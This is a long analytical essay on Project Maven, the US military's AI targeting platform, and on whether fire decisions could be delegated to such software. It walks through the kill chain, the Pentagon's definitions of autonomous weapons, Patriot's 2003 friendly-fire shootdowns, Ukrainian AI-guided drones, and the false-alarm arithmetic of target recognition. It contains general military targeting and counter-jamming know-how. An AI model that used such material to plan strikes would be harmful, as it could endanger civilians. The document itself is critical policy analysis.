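# Whether Project Maven and similar AI could be trusted to decide when to fire, and what would have to change

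## What Project Maven does, and what a fire decision is

Project Maven is the United States military's programme for using artificial intelligence (AI) in intelligence work and targeting. Its software searches drone video, satellite images and other data for possible targets, puts them on a shared map, and sends proposed strikes to the commander who must approve them and the unit that will fire. Palantir, which develops the main software, says that its product makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal.

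A proposal to drop that approval concerns the *fire decision*, which is the decision to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular time. The time matters as much as the target, because a missile launcher that a commander can lawfully destroy in an empty field at noon may be next to a full bus an hour later. *Delegation* means letting a machine make the fire decision within limits that people set beforehand, without a person approving each target.

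### From drone video to a system for every command

Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded Project Maven on April 26, 2017, with the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team the narrow first task of automating part of the work of watching drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms that detect and classify objects, and fit them into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. This was all intelligence work, and there is nothing in the memo about firing weapons. At the time, the Department of Defense said the project would focus first on 38 classes of objects and described a workforce swamped by millions of hours of video.

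The software reached the field quickly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, dates the software's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. It takes the date from the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project draws on more than 200 interviews. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main company involved.

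Palantir supplies the *Maven Smart System*, the software military staff use to see Maven's detections, choose targets and pass on strike orders. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses "Maven" for the whole programme, which also includes the recognition algorithms that feed Palantir's platform. Other companies built some of what runs on that platform. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice, developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 software and AI companies took part.

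Palantir won a five-year contract worth $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered his department to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September, which gives it its own line in the defence budget. He also moved oversight of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had run much of Maven, to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes Feinberg's order at length. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and decision-makers in one network.)

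By then all the combatant commands, the regional and functional headquarters that run American operations, were using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). James Mazol, a senior official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). On October 1 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its units, including reserves.

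The number of Maven users measures how far the military depends on the platform, but it is a poor guide to how many people use it to choose what to strike. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A Marine who files such a report presumably counts as a user just as much as an analyst who picks targets.

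### One target through the kill chain

The *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher parks under some trees beside a road.

The chain begins with sensor data. Staff decide what the drones and satellites should watch, and the platform gathers their data along with radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. Manson counted 179 separate data sources in use in 2024 at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. People in industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably.

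In the next step, detection, a computer-vision model finds the vehicle in the video and draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. The model is a program trained on labelled images to recognise objects such as trucks and launchers. The analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Work's team set out to automate detection in 2017, and it is still the most mechanical part of the chain because the model identifies objects by their appearance.

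Fusion combines that detection with other intelligence and requires more judgment. The platform shows the truck on a map with whatever else is known about the location. Analysts used to do this by consulting several disconnected systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. An analyst now has to judge whether the radio signal and the vehicle belong together, and what the crew is doing there.

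Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are starting to be used at this stage. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Analysts can't check a statement about intent against a picture, as they can with the label on a yellow box.

At nomination, the truck becomes a proposed target. The software keeps the list of targets and moves each entry through the process. People select the detection, rank it by priority, and filter the list down to what Probasco calls "lawful valid targets". The main legal test here is *distinction*, the duty to attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives.

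A person then chooses a weapon. The platform shows which aircraft, missiles or guns are in reach, and an algorithm proposes options and ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. This is ordinary optimisation, and a mistake in the ranking is more likely to waste fuel than to kill a bystander, although the choice of warhead affects how far the blast reaches.

Little public information exists about the next two steps, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal advice. In American practice, staff estimate the harm to civilians that a strike may cause, and military lawyers advise the commander. The relevant law is *proportionality*, which forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The Maven Smart System brings information about civilian populations into the same display, but CSIS describes no function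 that calculates expected harm or judges whether a strike is lawful. The only legal task for which CSIS describes using language models concerns the rules for sharing intelligence with allies. Such functions may still exist, since Palantir's list of capabilities is openly incomplete and much about the system is secret. But anyone who wants to delegate the fire decision has to specify what will estimate the harm and assess the legality of a strike, and the published descriptions identify nothing that does either.

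The request now travels through the software to the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. The commander makes the fire decision at this step, called *human approval*, which is a person's authorisation of a specific target before anyone fires at it. The commander also has a legal duty of *precautions*, which means taking feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, and cancelling an attack that proves unlawful. This duty continues after approval, so somebody has to keep watching the road until the missile lands.

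The user sends the strike order from the same screen. People may have little left to do at this stage. In *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan relays an example from a Palantir representative in which the company's software sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. After the strike, drones and satellites show the damage, analysts judge whether the launcher is destroyed, and the platform stores their assessment.

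People are therefore involved at nearly every step, but some steps leave them less judgement than others, and working faster reduces the time for all of them. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people made all of those decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. At that pace there is a considerable risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. CSIS says the system speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence covers speed and staffing, not the quality of the judgements.

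### Approving, supervising and standing aside

A *decision-support system* is software that informs or recommends a fire decision that a person makes. Probasco classifies the Maven Smart System as one, and the chain above supports this because the software finds, sorts and recommends, but nothing happens to the truck until a commander agrees.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually call Directive 3000.09, defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An *operator-supervised system* is a kind of autonomous weapon system in which a person watches and can stop an engagement. Supervision differs from approval in what happens when the person is busy or asleep: a strike that needs a commander's approval doesn't go ahead, but a supervised system can still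 fire because it doesn't need the supervisor's approval.

*Semi-autonomous* weapon systems fall between these, and they matter a great deal for Maven. Under the Department of Defense's definition, the machine may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets and even time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A machine can therefore run nearly the whole kill chain, and only the operator's control over target selection keeps such a system from being classed as autonomous.

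The proviso would no longer hold if the commander stopped approving trucks one at a time and instead issued a standing order to destroy any mobile launcher inside a given area until dawn. The model would detect a launcher, the ranking algorithm would assign a weapon, and the platform would send the message. Under the directive, writing that order would not count as selecting the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets or a model of tank does not count as one. The machine would therefore be selecting the targets, and Maven together with the launchers linked to it would make up an autonomous weapon system. Keeping an analyst to confirm each yellow box would help little, because the analyst would confirm only that the object is a launcher, and nobody would be deciding that this launcher should be struck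 now.

Maven on its own, without weapons, is harder to classify. The directive covers only weapon systems, and a targeting platform has no warhead. One could argue that the policy covers the missile battery but not the platform, which would be odd if the platform selected the targets. This question is still debated. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap here because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

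Perhaps not much engineering separates the two arrangements. Rozouvan reports that once a person approves a target, Palantir's software can connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets from a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, told her that a person remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. These are a supplier's statements about its own product, and they concern the underlying platform, so American commands may not have switched on the same features. Still, they suggest that the approval step remains because armed forces want it, and that the software would run without it.

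A former senior defence official made the same distinction when DefenseScoop asked about Feinberg's order. The official said that, as a programme of record, the system could in theory move from proposing targets for people to review to "doing targeting off of it", and that this would be "a big deal".

### One munition and a whole theatre

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons is about individual munitions, such as a small drone that flies to an area, circles, and dives on the first radar it detects. The drone selects its own target, so it is autonomous in the directive's sense, but before launch people have already decided that the area is worth a weapon, which weapon to use, and roughly when to use it. The drone carries one warhead and a few hours of fuel. If it hits the wrong thing, the damage is limited to one explosion, and its owners can decide not to launch another.

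Software that directs weapons across a theatre would take over more of those prior choices. It could decide which of several hundred candidates to strike first and with which weapon, and one model would assess all of them. Suppose the model mistakes a common type of water tanker for a missile launcher. A single munition with that fault might misidentify one tanker, but a theatre-wide system might misidentify every such tanker in the country on the same morning. The Pentagon says Maven helped it strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. At that pace, a fault affecting one strike in a hundred would cause more than three wrong strikes a day, possibly until somebody noticed the pattern in the damage reports.

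The larger system could in principle still make any one fire decision on better information than a circling drone, because it combines drone video with satellite images, signals and data on where civilians live. The drone has only its own sensor and cannot account for a school bus outside its field of view. But twenty launchers running on one model will tend to make the same mistake, whereas twenty tired officers will make different ones.

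### Will armed forces trust it, and should they?

Asking whether Maven could be trusted to decide when to fire raises two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether armed forces will delegate the decision, which depends partly on contracts, orders, commanders' habits and the fear of a faster enemy. The second is whether they would be right to delegate it. That depends on how often the system errs and whom the errors hurt, on what the law of war requires, and on whether some decisions to kill should be left to people however well a machine performs.

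Whether militaries will let AI decide when to fire is a separate question from whether they should. A military under missile attack might hand over the decision despite poor tests because its officers cannot keep up. Another might have excellent tests and still refuse, out of caution or because its generals dislike giving up authority. So a good argument that militaries will delegate the decision does not show that they should, and even a sound moral objection is weak evidence that they won't.

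Maven's growth is weaker evidence about the forecast than it first appears. The system has more than 100,000 users, but on the official account a person still decides when to fire. The users' reliance on it therefore shows only that the military trusts the software to find and arrange information. Feinberg calls "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of the Pentagon's plans, but the phrase could equally describe a commander with better maps or a battery that fires under a standing order.

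There is less public evidence on justification. When DefenseScoop asked how the transfer of Maven's oversight would work, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operations security. The former official found that explanation hard to accept because the department was posting videos of its strikes every day.

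## Which fire decisions could be handed over, and what would be gained

On October 1, 2026, Adam Telle, the acting Secretary of the Army, told his service to speed up work on "autonomous fires" so that units receive them by fiscal year 2028. The National Law Review lists the phrase among his instructions without defining it. The phrase could mean a gun that shoots down drones over an airbase, or software that picks which apartment block a missile hits. These uses need to be judged separately, so a proposal to drop human approval has to begin by specifying which decisions the machine would make.

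### What the order has to specify

The standing order to destroy any mobile launcher in an area until dawn limits the kind of target, the area and the duration, but not the number of strikes. It also leaves open what happens when civilians are near and whether anybody can still stop the machine.

Each limit guards against a different failure. The kind of target has to be something that sensors can recognise. "Missile launcher" may qualify, but "hostile vehicle" does not, because hostility depends on the driver's intent. Area and duration have to be set together because information about where civilians are becomes outdated. Under an order that runs until dawn, the system will still treat a valley as empty after refugees' cars have filled it. A cap on the number of strikes limits how many times a mistake can be repeated. If the model mistakes water tankers for launchers, and the order allows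 four strikes before a person reviews the results, the system will destroy at most four tankers before that review.

The limit on civilians is hard to write because sensors miss people. An order can forbid any strike when the sensors detect a bystander within the blast radius, but a drone's camera doesn't show people under a roof or in the back of a van. The power to stop the system is also of little use unless the person who holds it has a working link, a clear display and enough time. A supervisor with six seconds to veto a strike might manage it for one engagement, but not with forty running at once.

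### Four classes of decision

The decision to fire at incoming missiles and drones is the easiest to hand over. Speed, height and heading identify a missile fairly well, since few harmless objects fly at a warship at 300 metres a second just above the waves. If such a missile comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away, it arrives in about 83 seconds, and a gun that reaches only two kilometres has less than seven seconds to hit it. Ballistic missiles leave more time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. The Shahed, the slow attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, can take hours. Letting a machine decide may save the ship or the base when nobody could react in time, but the machine must still tell a missile from a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

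Decisions to fire on military vehicles and ships in places without civilians are somewhat harder to hand over. Tanks have a recognisable shape, air-defence radars emit a distinctive signal, and the commander usually has minutes or hours to decide. But the machine has to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones and real tanks from inflatable ones, and detect when a crew has climbed out to surrender. At sea it must distinguish warships from merchant and hospital ships. Somebody must also know that the area is free of civilians and remains so for as long as the order is in force. Handing over these decisions would allow strikes at distances, or under jamming, where no operator can keep a link to the weapon.

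When a launcher spends only ten minutes on a public road, the attacker has little time to decide and there are civilians all around. Appearance helps less here. ZIR, a Ukrainian target-recognition module, can identify tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025). But correctly identifying a minivan does not establish whether it carries shells or children. The machine would have to infer that from where the vehicle has been and what it has done, then predict who will be beside it when the missile lands. Handing over this decision would let the attacker hit targets that otherwise get away.

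People and buildings in towns are the hardest class of target. On the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Whatever caused the strike, the case shows why such targets are hard to recognize. A building's use can change completely while its roof stays the same, and the evidence may be a new wall or children arriving in the morning.

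It is no easier to tell what people are doing, since a man with a shovel may be digging a trench or an irrigation ditch. Buildings don't move, so the commander usually has hours or days to decide and gains little by deciding faster. Fighters in a street may leave only seconds to decide. Letting a machine decide would allow a faster response there, but that is also where a machine is least able to judge.

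| Class of decision | Time available | What the machine must recognise | What delegation would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming missiles and drones | Seconds to minutes; hours for slow drones | Speed, height and heading; friendly and civil aircraft | Survival when people react too slowly or too many weapons arrive together |
| Military vehicles or ships in areas without civilians | Minutes to hours | Military types, decoys, friendly forces, crews who surrender; any civilians entering the area | Strikes beyond radio range or through jamming |
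| Mobile targets that appear briefly among civilian traffic | Usually minutes | The military use of an ordinary-looking vehicle; who will be near it at impact | Hits on targets that would otherwise escape |
| People and buildings in towns | Hours or days for most buildings; sometimes seconds for people | Conduct, surrender and injury; the present use of a building | Very little for buildings; faster reaction against fighters |

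The classes describe situations, so one weapon can move between them during a single flight. A drone that follows a truck from empty steppe into a village has moved into a harder class, and an order written for the steppe no longer fits.

### Defences that already fire by themselves

Armed forces have for decades let machines fire at incoming missiles. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, fires at missiles that get past all other defences. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches, tracks and fires without further input. Aegis, which connects the radars and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers, works at longer range. Its crew can approve each engagement, or enter criteria such as speed, height and direction and let the system fire at whatever meets them. With both systems, people set the limits beforehand, and the weapon's short range or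 the ship's position helps keep the area it can fire into small.

Mistakes have still happened. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, the metallic strips that ships release to confuse incoming missiles. The battleship USS Missouri had released the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri.

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew authorises each launch, and an automatic one. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined how it performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot did its assigned job well. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas it was defending, and its crews engaged all nine. The board counted eight clear successes and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition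 forces.

Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that they were one British and one American fighter, and that three aircrew died. A human made a similar error in a third incident, when an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy one.

Patriot had no air-defence role in that war. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and in self-defence it could also engage anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The system classified one of the two aircraft it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. A limit on the kind of target was in force both times, but it protected neither aircraft because the system applied it using its own mistaken classification.

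Several failures contributed to that classification. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes could not reliably share and match what they were tracking, which left a battery "very much alone". The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

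Patriot's error rate depends on what it is measured against, which matters for any proposal to delegate firing decisions. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft and nine missiles. Measured against the coalition's 41,000 flights, the same two errors come to about one in 20,000. The system very rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile, but almost one engagement in five was a mistake because there were so many more aircraft than missiles.

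The same settings might have been right under a heavy missile attack, and the board acknowledged that such attacks would need an automatic design. The MIT slides crudely compare the thousands of deaths that could follow from failing to launch with the fewer than ten that could follow from launching wrongly. That comparison assumes that the missiles might carry chemical or nuclear warheads, which Iraq did not fire. But the Army used these settings in a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

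The board recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to the identification system. More control helps only if operators have some basis for doubting what their screens show. A psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. The shootings show that a written limit can fail in the field for reasons already known to the people who wrote it. But we can't tell from them whether a crew with the final say would have held fire, because the board's public summary doesn't give the mode each battery was using when it fired.

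### Munitions that hunt radars, and drones that lose their link

Delegating attack decisions also predates modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, circles and dives on radars without anyone approving the particular target. It recognizes a target mainly by its radar signal, which shows that a radar is operating but not who lives next to it. That makes the Harpy a reasonable fit for remote areas and a poorer one for a battery beside a housing estate. Public evidence on how often such munitions hit the wrong thing is limited.

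The record from Ukraine is larger, though the drones there mostly do something more modest. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by the picture from its camera. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so pilots tend to lose control of the drone just before it hits. Hills and Ukraine's own jamming can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

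Last-mile navigation gets around this. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target and confirms it by eye, then locks the system on, ideally from outside the jammed zone. The onboard computer follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. The attack continues even if the link fails, but while the link lasts the pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour.

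The CSIS study of Ukraine reports that this raises the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. The figures come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product. The same study puts highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent without any such help. A Ukrainian official cited by the Christian Science Monitor estimated in July 2024 that most units were hitting 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10. Guidance therefore multiplies a novice's hits perhaps sevenfold and roughly doubles an expert's. An army uses almost seven drones for each hit at a 15 percent hit rate, two and a half at 40 percent, and one or two at 75 percent. The gain is large on any of these baselines, but smaller for an army with good pilots than the study's main figures suggest.

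*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a September 2026 report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, describes a defence ministry trial in which seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and strike without the pilot touching the controls. Six companies hit at least twice. A drone that succeeds three times in four would hit at least twice in three attempts about 84 percent of the time, so six passes out of seven is roughly what one would expect from the 2025 estimates. But the sample is small, and the published scenario includes no jamming, decoys or civilian cars.

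The ministry says hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but it doesn't give the starting number, which was presumably small. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly two million built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analyst's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of its purchases in 2025.

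Most of this is not delegation as defined here, because the pilot has already chosen the vehicle and the moment. The pilot does give up the chance to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, and if the link is down, nobody can stop it when a bus pulls up beside the target. Artillery has always carried the same risk, because a shell can't be recalled either.

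Ukraine's Hornet drones appear to go further. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays an account from Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, who says operators launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them at Russian military targets "as they find them". The article also reports that recent targets include supply vehicles on the roads to Crimea. If Brown's description is accurate, the software chooses which vehicle to hit. Ukraine's defence ministry maintains that a human decides whether to use AI in a strike. Both statements can be true if the human decision is the launch, but launching a drone towards a stretch of road does not count as selecting a target under the Pentagon's definition.

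Observers disagree about how far this has gone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, found only limited uses of AI in new drones. A year later, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* said that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone had come closest. It also warned that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim.

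The reported hit rates, such as 75 percent, measure how often a drone reaches the vehicle its pilot picked, so they can't show whether such drones would choose targets well. A drone that picks its own targets could hit them just as reliably, even if one was a farmer's lorry. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warned that a system error on a 200-kilometre flight alone could make the drone a threat to civilians or friendly troops. He expects operators to remain for the medium term, guiding the drone to the right area before it searches on its own.

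### The military case

The case for delegation rests on speed, jamming, numbers and the safety of one's own people. The argument from speed is strongest for steps in the kill chain other than the decision to fire. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says that AI can cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, while humans keep the final decision. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens by quoting him. But if he is right, the final decision will take up a larger share of the total time. A ten-minute approval accounts for less than one percent of the total when finding and preparing a target takes twenty hours, but more than 90 percent when it takes one minute. A commander will then be tempted to shorten the approval too.

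Jamming is a simpler reason to hand over the decision to fire, because a drone that needs an operator's permission can't get it once the enemy has cut the link. *Defining Autonomy* calls the link the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share, since most of them crash or drift off course without it.

The case for handing over fire decisions rests partly on numbers. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which the CSIS explainer calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. According to GZERO Media (2026), which interviewed Katrina Manson, the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Given these figures and the hundredfold cut in targeting staff that Probasco reported, human staff begin to look like the scarce resource.

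The figures for targets processed don't show how many were struck, and the staffing comparison comes from exercises. Manson herself cautions, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the pace of strikes in Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI". The pace of an air campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach, and on how much of the target list existed before the war. Most importantly, the American military says that commanders approved the strikes throughout. Maven's record is therefore evidence of how much a force can do while commanders approve strikes, and it doesn't measure what the force would gain by dropping that approval.

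The safety argument is partly an argument for remote control, because soldiers can stay out of the trenches without handing over the decision to fire. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against assuming the machines were autonomous, since people had steered the ground robots by hand in a comparable operation in December 2024. The soldiers in that earlier operation made the decisions from outside the trenches.

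Autonomy can reduce both the number of people a drone strike needs and the risk to them, though most of the saving in staff comes from automating the flying. An FPV strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Delegating the fire decision removes only the commander's task, and the engineer still has to fit the charge. Drone crews near the front also risk detection and counterattack, and a weapon that needs no link to its crew lets them work from further back or leave after launch.

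### What approval costs in each class

Human approval adds little delay to strikes on buildings and other fixed targets. American planners prepare daily air sorties on a 72-hour cycle, which CSET describes as decades old and thinks AI could shorten. Ten minutes for a commander's approval is about 0.2 percent of that cycle, and would still be less than 1.5 percent if software cut the cycle to twelve hours. Much of Maven's work is of this kind. Palantir lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among the system's baseline capabilities, and the targets of deliberate planning will usually still be there the next day.

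A high volume of targets is a weaker reason to hand over fire decisions than it may seem. If each of 1,000 targets in a day received ten minutes from an officer with authority to approve it, the work would take 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, it would take about 104 officers. Lawyers and analysts would add to the total, and experienced people are scarce, but a military that can carry out a thousand strikes a day can pay for the staff to make the decisions. Staffing would become difficult only near the Army's hope of a thousand decisions an hour, including dismissals, which at ten minutes each would occupy 167 officers at any moment.

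Real approvals may take far less than ten minutes. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If so, removing approval would save even less time and remove less protection than the official account implies, but the obvious remedy for a hurried check is to allow more time for it.

When the potential targets are people in towns, the decision to fire sometimes has to be quick, as when a gunman appears at a window. But soldiers on the spot usually make that decision, and a headquarters platform is poorly placed to make it for them.

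Requiring human approval is most dangerous against incoming missiles and drones, because a late decision can lose the ship. The danger varies with the attack. In 2003, Patriot crews faced nine missiles in about thirty days, each with a flight time of minutes, and could probably have approved every launch. In October 2025, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, an average of 171 a day. Attacks on that scale make a good case for automation, but Ukraine has not handed over the whole decision. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (The drone finds and destroys the target itself, 2026) describes interceptor drones that chase a Shahed on their own only after an operator has locked them onto it. The Shahed is slow enough to give the operator time to do this. When a sea-skimming missile is seven seconds from the hull, the ship can fire in time only if a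 machine makes the decision.

That strongest case has little to do with Maven, because Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have their own radars and firing software. *Defining Autonomy* notes that the Maven Smart System was built for intelligence and targeting, not to direct thousands of unmanned craft in real time. So even if a ship's gun should fire by itself, that is almost no evidence about whether Maven should.

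Jamming is the best argument for delegating fire decisions against military targets in empty areas. A munition sent to find warships beyond radio range must choose its own target or hit nothing, and a mistake does limited damage if the area really is empty. But this argument supports delegating the decision to the munition rather than to Maven, which is used at headquarters. If the enemy has cut the link between headquarters and a missile battery, Maven can't send the battery a strike order, whether or not a commander has approved it. If the link works, the commander's approval can be sent over it too. Jamming therefore gives Maven a role only before the link is cut, in helping people choose the area, the duration and the number of munitions to send.

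That leaves the launcher on the public road, where the argument for delegating to Maven is strongest. The link works and the sensors have found the target, but it may be gone in ten minutes, and waiting for approval could mean losing it. How often that would happen depends on how quickly a commander can answer, and the wait can be shortened without removing the commander. An officer on watch with authority to approve this one kind of target might need a minute. Most of the delay would then come from the missile's flight, which takes nearly seven minutes over 100 kilometres at 250 metres a second.

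A proposal for Maven would have to show how many launchers escape during that one minute. The published figures on targets processed and staff saved don't include that number. A force could find it by logging whether each mobile target that escaped left before detection, while the strike was awaiting approval, or after the missile was in the air.

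## Testing whether the system identifies targets well enough

Logging the launchers that escape would show what a force loses by waiting for approval. The force would also need to know how often the software would fire at the wrong thing, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in a region are missile launchers. A program that never marks anything as a launcher would be right about the other 9,900 vehicles, so it would be 99 percent accurate even though it missed every launcher.

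### Misses, false alarms and precision

The *miss rate* is the share of real targets that the system fails to mark. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-targets that it marks as targets. *Precision* is the share of marked objects that are targets. Precision matters most in deciding whether to remove the commander, because if every mark led to a strike, precision would be the share of strikes aimed at the right kind of object.

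Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and the system finds 95 percent of them with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It marks 95 launchers and 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so its precision, the share of marked vehicles that are launchers, is only 49 percent. About half the missiles would go to trucks, tankers and buses. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent leaves about ten wrongly marked vehicles and raises precision to about 91 percent. To reach 99 percent, the system could make only one false alarm among all 9,900 other vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

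Precision also depends on how common the targets are. The table keeps the detection rate at 95 percent and changes the number of launchers.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Precision with 1% false alarms | Precision with 0.1% | Precision with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 49% |

The software therefore becomes less safe to leave unsupervised as a campaign succeeds. If the attacker destroys 90 of the 100 launchers, precision at a 0.1 percent false alarm rate falls from 91 to 49 percent, even though the software hasn't changed. The same arithmetic explains why Patriot's mistakes in 2003 made up a large share of its engagements despite being very rare relative to the number of flights.

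The people who set up the system can reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. Recognition software gives each object a score, and they choose the score above which it counts as a target. A stricter threshold might cut the launchers found from 95 to 70 and the false alarms from ten to two. Precision would rise from about 90 to 97 percent, but the system would miss 25 more launchers. An accuracy claim therefore means little without the threshold used to produce it.

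The false alarm rate also depends on whether testers count vehicles or looks, because a drone circling over a town may examine the same bus 20 times. If the system looks at each of the 9,900 harmless vehicles 20 times, and each look carries an independent 0.1 percent risk of a false alarm, about 2 percent of them will cause at least one false alarm, or nearly 200 vehicles.

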